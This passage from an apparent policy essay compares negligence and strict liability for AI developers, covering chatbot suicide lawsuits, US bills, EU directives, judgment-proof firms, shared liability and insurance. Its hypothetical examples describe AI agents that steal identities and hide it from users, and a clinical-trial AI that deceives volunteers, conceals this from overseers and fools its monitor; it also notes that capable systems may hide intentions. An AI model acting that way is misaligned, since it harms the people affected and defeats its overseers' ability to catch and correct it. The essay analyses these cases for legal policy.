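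Suppose a model is expected to do $100 million of harm. Standard monitoring costs $20 million and would cut the expected harm to $40 million. Adding an untried method would cost another $10 million and cut the expected harm to $15 million. Under negligence, a developer that installs the standard monitoring has taken reasonable care, so it owes nothing for the remaining $40 million of harm and would save nothing by adding the new method. Under strict liability, the developer pays for whatever harm remains, so spending $10 million on the new method would save it $25 million in expected damages.

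Courts can be more demanding than this example suggests. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Hand held that tugboat owners were at fault for not carrying working radios, even though this was not general custom in the industry, because a whole industry may lag behind. But anybody could buy a radio in 1928, when the tugs were caught in a storm. A court can hardly blame a developer for failing to use a technique that doesn't exist yet, so Weil's argument still holds for the research that matters most to him.

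Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, adds that negligence cases tend to focus on small decisions. When an SUV hits a pedestrian, courts ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether the driver should have bought a lighter car. Weil expects courts to treat AI the same way, checking whether a company used established safety techniques but not whether it should have built the model at all.

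Weil also thinks liability handles disagreement about the risks better than regulation does. A legislature has to settle on some view of the danger before it can write a rule, while a court can wait and see what happens. But the developer still has to act in advance, on its own view of the danger. A company that wrongly believes its model is harmless expects no lawsuits and takes no extra care. Weil's remedy is to make overconfident companies buy insurance.

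This incentive is also weaker when victims don't sue or when they lose in court. If only one victim in four sues and wins, the untried method saves the developer $6.25 million and is no longer worth spending $10 million on. Strict liability should raise the number of successful claims, because victims don't have to prove carelessness, but it won't help victims who never learn that a model harmed them.

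### Benefits the developer doesn't capture

Ramakrishnan's main objection is that strict liability makes a developer pay for all the harm its product does but doesn't reward it for all the good. For example, a feature that finds flaws in widely used software might earn its developer $5 million. It might also provide $30 million worth of added security to people who never pay the developer, and help criminals do $20 million of damage. Society would be $15 million better off with the feature, but a strictly liable developer would lose $15 million on it and remove it.

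In an 1880 English case about damage done by a traction engine, the judge took the harder line that a machine shouldn't be used if its earnings can't cover the damage it does. This seems fair when the owner gets most of the machine's benefits, but less fair for vaccines, which also protect people who don't take them. Ramakrishnan thinks liability has probably driven some vaccines off the market.

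Weil replies that governments should pay for the benefits separately, through grants, tax credits and prizes, instead of letting companies leave their victims uncompensated. That is a good answer to a developer threatening to give up AI altogether, but it works less well for decisions about what a model will do. If the developer receives a $100 million grant whether or not it offers the software feature, the feature still loses it $15 million. The grant would have to reward that feature specifically, and Ramakrishnan doubts that any government could run such a scheme across all the uses of a general-purpose model.

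Many of these decisions are ordinary. In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, a user asks what dose of a common medicine is safe. If the developer must pay whenever somebody uses the answer to harm themselves, it will train the model to refuse too often, and people who want to treat a headache will get less help. Under a negligence rule, the developer pays only if answering was unjustified.

But Ramakrishnan's argument needs courts to judge whether releasing a capability was justified by weighing its benefits against its risks. Weil's SUV example suggests that courts mostly avoid doing this. If Weil is right, negligence law protects useful releases by protecting nearly all releases, including reckless ones by companies that followed the usual procedures. Ramakrishnan would even have judges dismiss many misuse claims early, so that the threat of a trial doesn't scare developers away from useful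 features. Courts would then have even fewer chances to consider whether a release was justified.

The argument about benefits is also stronger for some benefits than for others. A developer can recover part of the cost of liability by charging its customers more, especially if its rivals face the same rule. Strangers who benefit from safer software pay the developer nothing.

### Misuse and open weights

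A rule that made developers pay for every harm their models contribute to would produce some absurd results. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns to break into a crypto wallet, and a university that takes a good model, retrains it badly as a medical diagnostician, and harms a patient. Almost nobody would want the developer to pay in either case unless it was at fault. The risk of misuse is also much harder to foresee, and therefore harder to insure, for a general-purpose model than for one that only reads X-rays.

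Limiting strict liability to abnormally dangerous capabilities would avoid these examples. It would cover designing a new virus but not sending email efficiently. Hacking is harder to classify. An autonomous attack on a power grid seems abnormally dangerous, but it involves finding flaws in complicated code, which is also part of a security engineer's job. Ramakrishnan thinks courts could draw the line only by judging how much risk each capability adds and whether the release was worth it, much as they do in negligence cases. Courts have also been reluctant to apply this form of strict liability to companies that sell dangerous things, such as guns, rather than to the people who use them.

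Ramakrishnan still calls it indefensible to free developers of responsibility for misuse. If monitoring tools are readily available, for example, OpenAI might reasonably have to watch for signs that a user is in danger. He argues that negligence lets a court consider what the developer knew and could have done.

Misuse is especially hard to control when a developer releases a model's weights, the numbers that make it work. Anyone can then download the model, retrain it and remove its safeguards, and the developer can't withdraw it. Ramakrishnan worries that strict liability would discourage these releases even when they help defenders and independent safety researchers. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for tighter control of AI, would treat the developer as the manufacturer unless a third party "substantially and unforeseeably" alters the model. Removing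 an open model's safeguards is a substantial change, but it is now very foreseeable, so the developer would probably stay responsible.

Weil concedes that tort law cannot cover every harm from open-weight models. He thinks Meta could plausibly be liable if terrorists used a modified version of one of its Llama models to build a bioweapon. But suppose Chinese companies learn from the same model, OpenAI feels pressure to hurry, and OpenAI's next model hurts someone. No court would make Meta pay for that, although Meta's release contributed to the harm. Weil therefore accepts that governments may need to regulate open-weight models directly.

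### Where the two proposals meet

Weil and Ramakrishnan are closer in practice than their labels suggest. Both have proposed rules for cases where a model does something that would be a tort if a person did it.

Ramakrishnan would keep negligence but add a "behavioral malfunction doctrine". A plaintiff who showed that a model had clearly malfunctioned could take the case to a jury without any other evidence of carelessness. Courts already do something similar when a barrel falls out of a warehouse window, because that doesn't usually happen when people are careful. In a stronger version of the rule, the developer would lose unless it proved that it had taken care. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel, says in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) that a court can infer fault when a driverless car runs a red light, without studying the car's software.

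Weil helped to design a Rhode Island bill, SB 358, that goes further. In his example, a user tells an agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent steals people's identities with fake emails and hides this from the user. Under the bill, the developer would be liable if a victim proved that the agent's conduct would have been a tort had a human done it, and that neither the user nor any company that had modified the model intended the conduct or could reasonably have foreseen it. For torts that depend on a state of mind, the court would presume that the agent had whatever intention the court would infer from a human behaving the same way, though the developer could try to rebut this.

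The identity thief's victims would reach a jury under either rule, but a developer with excellent safety practices could still win under Ramakrishnan's. SB 358 would make that developer pay, which keeps Weil's incentive for developers to find better precautions. The bill also avoids the absurd results that worry Ramakrishnan. The beginner robbed the crypto wallet on purpose, so the bill would leave the claim against the developer to ordinary negligence law.

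A malfunction rule would help the owner of the hacked database prove only breach, which was already the easier part. Ramakrishnan's separate proposal would matter more. He wants courts to recognize a duty to take care not to release agents that do things that would be torts or crimes if a person did them, even when the loss is financial. For the owner to benefit, courts would also have to apply that duty to tests inside the company.

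### What developers learn and what they publish

Ramakrishnan's more worrying objection to liability also applies to the rule he prefers. The public depends on frontier developers to discover what their models can do, but the fear of lawsuits gives developers a reason not to look. If a developer releases a model after a test reveals a danger, a jury may treat the test as proof that the developer knew, whereas a developer that never ran the test can say the danger was unforeseeable. This excuse won't work for dangers that every competent company tests for, because failing to test would itself be careless. It works best for new dangers, which are the ones Weil most wants companies to look for.

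Strict liability should do less to discourage companies from looking for dangers. A developer that has to pay whether or not it knew about a danger can save money by finding it before it causes harm. But developers still have a reason to keep quiet under both rules, because victims can learn from a published incident report whom to sue. Some victims, like the owners Anthropic first reached, would otherwise not know about the harm. According to Axios, more than a dozen state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve its documents after it disclosed the Hugging Face break-in.

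In the United States, Federal Rule of Evidence 407 is meant to reduce this problem. Under the rule, a plaintiff can't use a repair made after an accident to prove that the defendant had been careless before it. But many courts don't extend this protection to the investigation that found the fault, and an investigation is what the public most needs from a developer.

The 2026 incidents don't show how strong the effect is. Anthropic searched its records and published what it found, while Google confirmed its incidents only after a newspaper reported them. Both companies faced much the same law, so something else must explain part of the difference. Ramakrishnan concludes that liability alone is inadequate and in some respects perverse. He wants regulators or neutral experts to have the power to make sure developers investigate properly.

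### The chatbot lawsuits

The most important cases so far are about chatbots and suicide. Their strengths and weaknesses are the opposite of those in a claim over a hacked database. A death is plainly a harm that courts compensate, but the family has to show that the chatbot caused it and that the law treats the chatbot as more than a source of words.

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies after her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to characters on its app, killed himself in 2024. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss most of the case. As UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* explains, the court ruled that the app could be a product because Garcia's claims were about defects in its design, not the ideas it expressed. The court also let claims against Google continue, including one that treated Google as a component supplier. That claim matters to frontier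 developers because their models run inside many other companies' apps.

The ruling is a useful but weak precedent. A judge at that stage has to assume that the plaintiff's allegations are true, and other courts don't have to follow a single trial judge. As Ramakrishnan notes, news came in January 2026 that Character Technologies and Google had agreed to settle Garcia's case and four related ones, so no higher court will now review the ruling.

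In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in a California court in August 2025, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine allege that ChatGPT encouraged him to kill himself. They also allege that OpenAI cut months of planned safety testing to a week to launch a model one day before Google's. OpenAI has denied responsibility and blamed Adam's misuse of ChatGPT. Ramakrishnan still describes the parents' claims as allegations in 2026. In August 2026, Axios counted a dozen lawsuits against OpenAI over deaths, mental distress and other harm.

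A later suit is much closer to the third-party problem. In December 2025, First County Bank sued OpenAI on behalf of the estate of a woman whose son had killed her. The suit alleges that ChatGPT supported his delusion that she was plotting against him. Her son was the one using ChatGPT, so she had no chance to choose a safer chatbot.

The allegation about rushed testing illustrates an advantage of negligence liability that Ramakrishnan draws from other scholars. A plaintiff who has to prove carelessness has a reason to uncover internal emails and test results, and the publicity can hurt a company more than the damages. But Ramakrishnan doesn't think this justifies making injured people prove more than they should have to. Settlements also limit the benefit, since a company can pay to end a case before the public sees much of the evidence.

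### Proposals in Congress

Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, argue that existing liability laws would work better than new rules. The database owner's difficulties suggest that Bessent and Sacks are too optimistic. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, wants changes to the law before relying on it. Courts may not make those changes themselves. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law if they see AI as socially useful.

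On October 7, 2026, Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, in a statement carried by Targeted News Service. The act would make it easier for third parties harmed by AI agents to sue the developers for damages, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). How much it helps them will depend on whether they can recover purely financial losses and whether they have to prove carelessness, both of which lawmakers could still change.

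Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have introduced a bill that would make both developers and the people operating agents liable for hacking by those agents, with criminal as well as civil penalties (Graham (2026), *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). When Hawley announced the plan, he said it would cover reckless design by developers and reckless deployment by users, Roll Call reported. Recklessness usually means ignoring a known risk, which is harder to prove than negligence, so a setup error that nobody noticed might not qualify. The bill would improve on current law mainly if it let victims recover losses that negligence law leaves out.

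The AI LEAD Act of 2025 would apply product liability to AI systems. According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025), individuals and state attorneys general could sue developers in federal court over defective design, missing warnings and broken promises about a product. Companies that deploy an AI system could be liable for modifying it without permission or misusing it, but could ask to leave the case if the developer was available and able to pay. The Act would also settle the dispute over whether AI software is a product.

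### Europe's two directives

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, and applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after December 9, 2026. An injured person must prove the same things as under the 1985 directive and still doesn't have to prove fault. The revised directive expressly covers medically recognized psychological harm.

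The biggest changes concern proof. If a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary use, which is close to the rule that Ramakrishnan recommends for American negligence law. If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or a causal link once the claimant shows that it is likely. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

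Developers also stay responsible for defects that later arise from their own updates or from a model's continued learning under their control. The directive does not cover free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. It may be hard to tell whether this exemption applies to a large company that gives away a model to attract customers for its other services.

These rules should help a European family with a claim like the Raines', but only individuals can claim compensation, so a company whose database is hacked gets nothing. The directive also keeps the old defense for undiscoverable defects. A developer therefore doesn't have to pay for dangers that no one yet understands, which weakens the incentive Weil cares about.

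A second law, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped companies as well as individuals bring fault-based claims under their country's law, for any kind of damage it recognizes. The European Commission proposed it in 2022. A victim would have had to show that the defendant broke a duty of care meant to prevent that kind of damage, and that the AI system's output caused the damage. The court could then have presumed that the defendant's fault influenced the output, if this was reasonably likely. Courts could also have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems.

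The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. European businesses now have to rely on national law, which varies. French law is fairly open to claims for financial loss, while Germany's general negligence rule mostly excludes them. A company whose database was ransacked by a model might therefore have a decent claim in France but a poor one in Germany.

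## When the harm is larger than the developer can pay

A legal claim is worth no more than the defendant can pay. Any frontier developer could compensate the owner of a breached database, but the victims of an engineered pandemic or a long power grid failure would have much larger claims. For a sense of scale, *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites estimates of $125 billion in damage from Hurricane Katrina and $16 trillion in costs to the United States from the coronavirus pandemic.

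A developer facing claims on that scale would be judgment-proof, and its victims would go partly uncompensated.

### Why limited assets mean limited care

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause an accident. He would lose everything whether he owed $30,000 or $100,000, so he takes only as much care as a $30,000 accident would justify.

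The same reasoning applies to a developer with assets *A* whose model could do harm *H*. If the developer spends *x* on precautions, the probability of the harm is *p*(*x*), which falls as *x* rises. Society wants the developer to choose the *x* that minimizes

*x* + *p*(*x*) · *H*.

But a strictly liable developer can't lose more than it has, so it minimizes

*x* + *p*(*x*) · min(*H*, *A*).

Suppose a $450 million precaution would cut the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe from 0.1% to 0.05%. Society's expected loss would fall by $500 million, so the precaution is worth its price. But a company worth $800 billion would save only $400 million in expected damages, and a company worth $20 billion would save only $10 million, so neither would buy it.

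Limited assets also encourage companies to do dangerous things they shouldn't do at all. Releasing this model without the precaution costs society $1 billion in expected harm. The smaller company expects to pay only $20 million of that, so it would release the model for a profit of $100 million.

Shavell found that negligence liability suffers less from this problem than strict liability does, because a careful company owes nothing under negligence even if the catastrophe happens. The $450 million precaution costs less than the expected harm it prevents, so a court applying Learned Hand's test should find a company negligent for skipping it. Buying the precaution would therefore remove the company's entire 0.1% risk of paying damages, rather than the half it would remove under strict liability.

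| What the company is worth | Expected saving under strict liability | Expected saving under negligence |
|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $10 million | $20 million |
| $800 billion | $400 million | $800 million |
| $1 trillion | $500 million | $1 billion |

The $800 billion company would now buy the precaution. This is an advantage of negligence over the strict liability that Weil prefers, but it depends on two conditions. The court must know that the precaution existed, which rules out the untried methods Weil most wants to encourage. The court must also reject the defense that the catastrophe would have happened anyway. The precaution prevents only half of these catastrophes. If the company could escape liability for the other half by proving that the precaution would have made no difference, buying it would again save the company only $400 million. The $20 billion company wouldn't buy the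 precaution under either rule.

Money that a company spends on precautions is no longer available to pay victims, which slightly favors safety by lowering the net cost of precautions to the company. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, points out that this effect is smaller when accidents are unlikely. In the example, spending $450 million on precautions would reduce the company's expected damages by an extra $225,000, or 0.05% of the amount spent.

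### Which developers could pay

Trout asked which AI companies could survive a $20 billion liability, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover. Using figures from mid-2025, Trout concluded that Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could all pay, since each had net assets in the hundreds of billions. Smaller startups such as Mistral and Cohere probably couldn't. OpenAI and Anthropic were harder to judge. Most of their value lay in their staff and algorithms, which creditors can't easily sell, but they might have been able to raise the money if the disaster hadn't scared investors away.

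Startups' finances change quickly, so OpenAI's and Anthropic's may be different now. But $20 billion is less than a sixth of the damage from Hurricane Katrina, so a company that passes Trout's test could still be judgment-proof for the harms people worry about most.

Trout was surprised to conclude that developers' inability to pay for the largest harms isn't the industry's main problem. The standard theory counts only a company's current assets, but its owners also care about future profits, and its executives care about things other than money. Trout doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of an accident.

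Counting future profits doesn't change the example, because a company's market value already includes the profits investors expect. But a catastrophe might destroy much of that value long before any court ruled. If the owners would lose nearly everything anyway, the threat of damages gives them little further reason to prevent the catastrophe.

### Evidence from factories and oil wells

No AI company has yet caused a catastrophe it couldn't pay for, so the best evidence comes from other industries. Under the American Superfund law, the government can make companies pay to clean up toxic sites. Some federal appeals courts used to make a parent company pay for a bankrupt subsidiary's cleanup if the parent had controlled the subsidiary or could have, while others used a narrower test. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court rejected the broad tests and held that a parent was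 liable as an operator only if it had run the polluting facility itself.

The ruling gave parent companies new protection in some parts of the country but changed little elsewhere. In *The Limits of Limited Liability*, Akey and Appel (2020) used data on 6,953 parent companies to compare plants in the two groups of regions before and after the ruling. They compared each plant with others that had the same parent or used the same chemicals, so a bad year for one company or one chemical shouldn't distort the results.

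In the five years after the ruling, plants whose parents had gained protection increased their toxic ground pollution by 5–9% relative to other plants. They also made 15–17% fewer production changes to reduce pollution, such as modifying equipment. Output and employment hardly changed, so the plants probably polluted more because they took less care. The effect was concentrated in the less solvent subsidiaries, which fits the theory because a parent doesn't need protection from bills its subsidiary can pay.

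Companies can also add their own legal barriers. The Strategic Management Society's *New study suggests major chemical corporations hide most polluting activities in subsidiaries* reports that each extra layer of corporate hierarchy was associated with a 39% increase in toxic emissions. This is weaker evidence than a court ruling provides, because companies choose their own structures, and those with the dirtiest plants may have the most reason to add layers.

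A 2001 Texas law did the opposite of *Bestfoods* by making companies put more money at risk. It required every oil and gas producer to post a bond, either by depositing assets with the state or by buying an insurer's promise to pay if the producer went out of business and left a mess. Insurers charge more to producers with weak finances or bad safety records. The economist Judson Boomhower studied the law in *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets* (2015) and *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019). Each company had to comply at its next annual license renewal. Renewal dates depended on when companies had first applied, so Boomhower could compare companies that already had bonds with similar ones that didn't need them yet.

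About 6% of producers left the market immediately, which pushed the exit rate almost 70% above its usual level. Most of them were small, and they were more likely than other producers to have poor environmental records. Among the producers that stayed, the smallest 80% cut production by about 5%, while the largest 20% kept production unchanged.

Safety improved a great deal. Companies that go out of business sometimes leave behind unsealed "orphan" wells, which can pollute groundwater. In the *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There’s No Tomorrow”*, Boomhower reports that departing companies left 65% fewer orphan wells per lease they had operated. Violations of water protection rules fell by 25%, and blowouts, or uncontrolled well eruptions, fell by 69%. To account for other possible changes in the industry, Boomhower also compared Texas with Louisiana and still found a 51% fall in blowouts.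 According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), violations dropped noticeably among small drillers but not among large ones, which suggests that the small companies' inability to pay had been part of the problem.

But the bonds were too small to solve the problem. In 2015 they covered only a sixth of the state's cleanup costs, according to the Pulitzer Center (2021). Texas now has a record backlog of more than 11,000 orphan wells, according to Mother Jones' *Texas Is Lousy With Podunk Oil Wells, Creating Headaches for Landowners* (2026). Companies can also transfer a well before they have to pay for its cleanup. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, by Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, found that low-earning wells are especially likely to pass to low-earning companies, and that the new owners are less likely to seal them.

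### What carries over to AI

The same incentive should apply to AI developers, because it depends on how much a company can lose, not on what it makes. The ways of avoiding liability should carry over too. A large developer could put its riskiest experiments in a subsidiary with few assets. A startup could sell an aging model to a company with no assets to lose, as drillers do with aging wells.

The effects in Texas are a poor guide to how large the effects on AI developers would be. Sealing a well typically costs between $20,000 and $180,000, according to NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells*, and an insurer can look up how many wells a driller has abandoned. Nobody has comparable records for AI catastrophes, and no insurer could write a bond for $1 trillion.

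The largest drillers hardly reacted because they could already pay for their accidents. The largest AI companies couldn't pay for the worst accidents, so in this respect they are more like the small drillers. Texas could also lose 6% of its thousands of producers without much disruption, but losing one frontier developer would matter a lot. It might make the race safer, since in several of the race models, companies take fewer risks when they have fewer competitors, but it would also give the remaining companies more power.

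Shavell reviewed the usual remedies in 1986. The state could bar companies from operating without enough assets, but requiring $1 trillion would shut down nearly every developer, including any whose models did far more good than harm. For this reason, the best asset requirement in his 2005 model is always less than the full harm. Criminal penalties could deter executives who have little money at stake, though prisons are expensive. Compulsory insurance also has problems. Safety regulation works even on a company with no money, provided the regulator knows what to require. Two newer proposals try to make liability work instead.

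### Charging for near misses

Weil accepts that no court can collect damages for a catastrophe that bankrupts the developer or destroys the legal system. He therefore wants to charge developers for the risk of catastrophe when they cause a smaller harm that could easily have been much worse. Courts would do this with punitive damages, which go beyond what the victim lost.

In his example, an AI system is running a clinical trial of a risky drug. It can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and pressures people into taking part. It hides this from the people in charge and fools another AI system meant to monitor it. The drug makes 100 people very ill, and each suffers $100,000 of harm. The court also finds that deploying such a system carried a 0.2% risk of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost is $2 billion, so each of the 100 victims gets $20 million in punitive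 damages on top of the $100,000.

Even a $20 billion company could pay the total bill of $2.01 billion. Under ordinary strict liability, that company would expect to pay at most $40 million for the same 0.2% risk, because it could never lose more than $20 billion.

However, an award of $2 billion is right only if every deployment this dangerous leads to a near miss and a successful lawsuit. If one in ten does, the developer expects to pay $200 million for a $2 billion risk. The court could multiply the award by ten, but $20 billion is everything the company has. If near misses were any rarer, the award needed would again be more than the company could pay.

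#### Legal barriers

American courts usually award punitive damages only against a defendant that acted maliciously or recklessly, which Weil thinks most victims of AI couldn't prove. He argues that state courts and legislatures both have the power to drop this requirement.

The size of the award is a harder problem, because Weil's punitive damages are 200 times the victims' losses. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few awards far above a single-digit multiple of the victim's losses would be constitutional, and legislatures can't override a constitutional limit. Weil notes that some precedents support high multiples. In *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), for example, the Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages for $19,000 of actual harm, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost its victim far more. But that defendant had acted in bad faith, and the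 party suing was the one its scheme had threatened. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court ruled that juries can't use punitive damages to punish a company directly for harming people outside the lawsuit. Nearly everyone at risk from a $1 trillion catastrophe would be outside the lawsuit, though a court might treat charging a company for a risk differently from punishing it for an injury.

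Weil's proposal also works only if a victim can win an ordinary claim. The 2026 intrusions are the kind of incident he has in mind, since the models did limited damage but might have done more. Yet the owner of the hacked database would probably lose under current American law because its losses were mostly financial, so there would be no award to increase. A developer facing a $2 billion bill for $10 million of harm would also have a strong reason not to disclose a near miss.

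#### Estimating the risk

The award depends on the jury's estimate of a probability that nobody knows how to measure. If the jury chose 0.02% instead of 0.2%, the award would fall to $200 million, and if it chose 2%, it would rise to $20 billion. Experts wouldn't narrow this range much. Friedman cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median estimate of the chance that AI causes an extinction-level event was 5%, while a tenth of respondents put it at 25% or more. A jury would have to estimate something even harder, the risk from one system on the day its developer released it.

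Weil calls this a formidable challenge and has encouraged safety researchers to work on it. But he argues that regulators face the same problem, because nobody can decide whether a precaution is worth taking without some idea of the risk. He adds that a jury will at least have seen how the system failed.

Weil is right that regulators have to guess too, but a rougher guess is often enough for them. A regulator deciding whether to require the $450 million precaution needs to know only whether it would prevent more than $450 million of expected harm, and would make the same decision whether the true figure was $5 billion or $50 billion. In Weil's scheme, a tenfold error in the estimate means a tenfold error in the award. Seeing the failure could also mislead a jury, because the developer's lawyers would emphasize that the system was caught, while the victims' lawyers would say it was deceptive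 enough to do anything.

#### If the catastrophe comes first

Weil concedes that his scheme fails if near misses are unlikely. A developer that doesn't expect a near miss won't expect to pay for one, however large the award would be.

Weil doesn't see strong reasons to expect this, but his own example shows how it could happen. The clinical trial system revealed its intentions while pursuing a small goal, and he suggests that it may have been shortsighted or understood its situation poorly. A more capable system might hide its intentions until it could do much more damage, so the most dangerous systems might be the least likely to provide a warning. A developer might also prevent the small accidents that lead to lawsuits without making a catastrophe any less likely. Weil acknowledges this possibility and accepts that other policies might then be necessary.

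### Making rivals pay the rest

Friedman proposes *shared residual liability*, which doesn't depend on a near miss. If a frontier developer caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay all the damages, the other frontier developers would have to pay the rest. American states already do something similar with insurers. When one fails, the others contribute to a fund that pays its customers' claims. Each developer's share would depend on how risky it was, which Friedman suggests estimating from its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI.

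Besides getting victims more money, the proposal would give developers a reason to monitor one another's safety, the effect that gives a shorter version its title, *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*. For example, a careless startup with $20 billion in assets might have a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of harm. If that harm occurred, four rivals with equal shares would have to cover the missing $80 billion, so each would face an expected loss of $200 million. To reduce that risk, they might share safety methods with the startup, press it to accept outside audits, or agree on common safety practices. Friedman also suggests that they could insure one another through a jointly owned company, as many large American law firms do, and give better terms to members that took more precautions.

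#### Waiting for someone else to act

Suppose making the startup safe would cost $300 million. Doing so is worth $200 million to each of its four rivals, or $800 million in total, so, as with safety research, no company would do it alone. The rivals could split the cost and pay $75 million each. Such an agreement seems possible with so few developers, but they would have to negotiate it while competing for the same customers.

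The startup might also take more risks if it knew others would pay for them. Friedman's main answer is to make the responsible company spend everything it has before its rivals pay anything. He isn't sure this is always wise, because the bankrupt company might have been close to an important safety discovery, or a less scrupulous company might buy what was left of it. Alternatively, rivals could pay earlier but treat the money as a loan that the responsible company must repay.

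If the startup has to use up its own money first, the most it can lose is still $20 billion. Its own incentive to be careful therefore doesn't improve, and any extra safety has to come from pressure by its rivals.

It isn't clear that rival developers could put much pressure on each other. Shavell wrote that making other parties liable reduces risk to the extent that they have money at stake and can control the company causing the danger. Rival developers have the money, but they don't control each other's tests or release dates, and they usually can't see what goes wrong inside other companies. A large investor, or a cloud provider that could switch off a developer's computers, might be better able to supervise it.

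#### Cooperation that goes too far

Rivals would need to meet, exchange information and agree on limits, which can draw scrutiny under American antitrust law. Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements would probably hold up in court, since courts weigh their benefits against the damage to competition, but he suggests an explicit exemption to remove any doubt.

A broad exemption would be dangerous. Companies that agree to delay risky models could also agree to delay expensive improvements or keep prices high. They would have a particular reason to keep newcomers out, because a startup that can cause a catastrophe but can't pay for it adds to what everyone else may have to pay. Because some of their complaints about startups would be justified, officials would find it hard to recognize the unjustified ones.

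Shared liability could also unite the industry against victims. Friedman notes that the scheme works only if courts hold the responsible company liable. But once that company ran out of money, the other developers would have to pay the remaining damages, so they would be better off if the victims lost. Most of the people best able to explain to a court what the company did wrong would work for those developers.

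#### Careful companies with careless rivals

A company that had done everything right could be billed $20 billion for a decision it had opposed. If it had only $15 billion, it would go bankrupt, and someone else would have to pay the remaining $5 billion. A large enough catastrophe could bankrupt several careful developers along with the careless one.

Friedman defends this by arguing that somebody always bears the cost that the responsible company can't pay. At present the victims bear it, and they had even less influence over the company than its rivals did. The rivals also know about the risk in advance and can prepare by charging their customers a little more.

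Friedman also says that safer companies would pay less, but his suggested formula doesn't guarantee this. It uses computing power, model size and revenue, which mostly measure how big a developer is. A large company with excellent safeguards could pay more than a small, reckless one, and improving those safeguards wouldn't lower its share. The formula could use safety records and audit results instead, but somebody would have to inspect the companies to collect them. He hoped to leave much of that work to rivals because regulators are too slow and know too little.

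## Whether compulsory insurance can do the regulator's work

Under compulsory insurance, a developer couldn't release a model without cover for the harm it might do to others. The insurer would estimate the risk, inspect the company, and set a premium and conditions to match. It would have a reason to inspect carefully, because it loses money when its customer has an accident, and unlike a rival developer, it doesn't compete with the company it inspects. The developer would pay toward a possible catastrophe every year, even if none occurred.

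Suppose a strictly liable startup worth $1 billion has a 1% chance each year of causing $10 billion of harm. Without insurance, its expected loss is $10 million a year, because it can't lose more than it has. A fair premium for $10 billion of cover would be $100 million a year, ten times as much, so a sensible owner would buy the cover only if the law required it.

Suppose a $30 million precaution would halve the risk. It would save the uninsured startup only $5 million, so the startup doesn't take it. If the startup is insured and its premium falls in line with the risk, the precaution saves it $50 million, so it takes it. But if the insurer can't tell whether the startup has taken the precaution, the premium stays at $100 million either way and the startup saves nothing. It has even less reason to be careful than it had without insurance, because the insurer will pay for the accident. Economists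 call this tendency of insured parties to take less care *moral hazard*.

Overconfidence is another reason to make insurance compulsory. Trout argues that the company willing to build the most powerful agents fastest is probably also the one that most underestimates the danger, and people who underestimate a danger don't insure against it.

### Evidence from underground fuel tanks

The best evidence on whether premiums change behavior comes from American gas stations. Underground fuel tanks rust and leak into drinking water. Since the late 1980s, federal rules have required owners to carry at least $1 million in coverage for each leak, partly because cleaning up a serious one can cost more than a small station will ever earn. Private insurance was expensive and hard to find at first, so many states set up their own funds. In Michigan, Illinois and Indiana, the owner of a rusty old tank paid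 the same small fee as the owner of a new one, and fuel taxes covered most of the cost.

By the mid-1990s, claims had bankrupted the funds in Michigan and Illinois. Illinois raised its fuel tax to rescue its fund, but Michigan closed its fund to new claims, and from July 1995 tank owners there had to buy private insurance. Private insurers did charge more for tanks at greater risk of rusting. One large insurer in 2004 charged from $185 a year for a new double-walled tank to $1,850 for the oldest single-walled ones. Over 30 years, a double-walled tank saved its owner more than $5,300 in premiums, in present value, and cost at most $3,000 more than a single-walled one.

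*Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) used records of about 236,000 tanks to compare leaks in the three states before and after Michigan's change.

| | Leaks per 100 sites a year, 1990–94 | Leaks per 100 sites a year, 1996–2003 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan (private insurance from 1995) | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61% |
| Illinois (state fund throughout) | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46% |
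| Indiana (state fund throughout) | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49% |

Leaks fell everywhere as owners closed or upgraded old tanks to meet new federal standards, but Michigan's leak rate fell further than Illinois's. The difference was 1.53 leaks per 100 sites, or 23% of Michigan's starting rate. Yin and colleagues estimate that the switch prevented more than 3,000 leaks over eight years and saved about $400 million in cleanup costs.

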